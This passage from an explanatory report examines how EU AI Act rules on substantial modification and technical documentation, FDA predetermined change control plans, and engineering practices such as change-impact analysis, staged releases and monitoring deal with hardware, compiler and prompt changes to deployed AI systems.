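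| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Commission's *Recital 177* equates a "significant change" in substance with a substantial modification. Until such a change, a provider can sell new units of an older model under the exemption. This gives providers a reason to leave a design alone or to argue that a change is minor. An older system could run on new chips for years without an assessment if nobody counts the chips as part of its design.

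### What the provider has to write down

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to cover much more of the configuration than a model card does. The documentation must describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the versions of relevant software and firmware (the built-in programs that control a device), and how the software components feed into one another. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, any changes it determined in advance, and relevant changes it makes over the system's life.

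A separate item covers the computing resources that the provider used to develop, train and test the system. An inspector who compared this item with the description of the intended hardware could notice that the provider had tested on one chip and planned to sell the system on another. The list does not specifically require the provider to compare the system's answers on the two chips. It also describes the system as the provider intends it to run, so it would not show which server handled a particular request or how large the batch was.

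The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its tools and components. These agreements must set out the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. Much serving software, including vLLM, is open source, so a provider could depend on a program whose developers have no duty to explain which kernel it selects or why.

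### Which changes the rules would catch

The Act treats a new chip, a new compiler and a new system prompt differently.

| Change | Place in the technical documentation | Mentioned as a possible reason for a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New type of chip | The description of the intended hardware | No |
| New compiler | The list of relevant software versions | Not by name, but the European Commission's *Recital 128* mentions a change of "operating system or software architecture" |
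| New system prompt | No specific entry, though it could count as a relevant change | Not in the Act, but CERRE includes revised prompts in a list it proposes for future guidance |

CERRE's proposed list also covers fine-tuning, new tools, altered filters and changes to human oversight, but not chips or compilers. The Commission was still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published the paper in June 2026.

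None of these changes is exempt. If a new chip made a recruitment program less accurate for older applicants, and the first assessment had not anticipated this, the change could be a substantial modification. But the legal test depends on the change's effect, and a provider who expects a new compiler not to change the system's answers has little reason to check. Without checking, the provider may never learn that the system needs a new assessment. The rule works best when people already suspect that a change will have an effect, which was not the case when Anthropic removed its workaround.

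General-purpose assistants such as GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code are not high-risk systems simply because somebody could use them for a high-risk purpose. CERRE points out that they generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. A company that builds a recruitment tool on one of them becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have the tool assessed. If the developer then replaces the underlying model, the tool may need another assessment, depending on whether the first one already covered such a change.

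Once the Commission has assessed a code of practice as adequate, developers of general-purpose models can rely on it to show that they meet their own duties under the Act. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and following one does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies.

### Plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device in advance. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a manufacturer can include a change plan in its first marketing application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a later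 edition.

Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays could agree in advance to recalculate the program's threshold whenever a hospital updates its machines, and specify how many images it will use and how accurate the new threshold must be.

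Such a plan is more demanding than a promise to test later, because the manufacturer has to choose the tests before it knows the results and can't lower the standard after a disappointing score. But the plan covers a change of chip or compiler only if somebody thought to include it, and even then the agreed tests may miss an unexpected effect.

### How to keep a system safe without stopping maintenance

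Repeating every test after every change would soon make maintenance impossible. Suppose a full set of tests takes two days and an operator makes five changes a week. Each week's changes would need ten days of testing, so the backlog would keep growing. Some of the waiting changes would be security fixes, and delaying those is dangerous too. The operator could test all five changes together once a week, but then a failure could come from any one of them or any combination.

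*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a mismatch between fast-changing AI systems and the careful documentation that a safety case needs. To keep a case current, someone must continually collect and check evidence and record which version of the system it belongs to. According to the paper, this work lacks common standards and reliable automation, and developers of the most capable systems will probably need both.

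In change-impact analysis, engineers identify which claims a change could affect and repeat only the tests for those claims. The Blue Guide's rule about unaffected aspects relies on the same reasoning. The analysis works well for a part with a narrow connection to the rest of the system. If the shop replaces a filter that can only block finished messages, the engineers need to test what the filter blocks, but they don't have to retest the model's knowledge of products. A new compiler or adapter can affect every answer, so the analysis saves little work. The analysis fails when engineers don't know about a connection, as when an optional package changed which kernel ran Clef.

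Another approach is to freeze the configuration so that the old evidence stays relevant. The operator keeps the same weights, software and type of chip between assessments, which also makes faults easier to reproduce. However, the operator has to go without security fixes and may eventually run out of replacement chips. It also cannot freeze everything, since chips can become defective with use and a hospital may update the X-ray machines that supply the images.

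In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small proportion of users and waits before giving it to the rest. If the shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and the new version receives 1% of them, it will handle 3,000 in three days. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations then has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but somebody must also recognise it. A customer who types in a card number may not know that the assistant should never have asked for it. The early users also bear the risk of any failure. If the servers running the new version are less busy than the others, a fault that depends on batch size may not appear until the full release.

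An operator can also monitor the system in use, which is the only one of these measures that covers changes nobody made on purpose, such as a failing chip or a new kind of customer. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. A monitor that searched the assistant's messages for requests for payment details could have alerted the shop the first time the rule disappeared, but only after the customer had seen the request. Monitoring also requires something to measure, which makes it hard to detect bad advice that users accept without complaint.

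Planning changes in advance, as the FDA allows, does not fully cover cases where several systems depend on one another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses AI programs from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises alarms less readily for those with a low risk estimate, to avoid giving staff too many false alarms.

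The maker of the risk program retrains it on more recent patients, following a plan from its original assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward program's developers validated their thresholds with the old scores. The ward program may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The ward program's maker has no modification to assess, and the risk program's maker has kept to its plan. To detect this, someone would have to test the two programs together, and the hospital may be the only organisation that has both.
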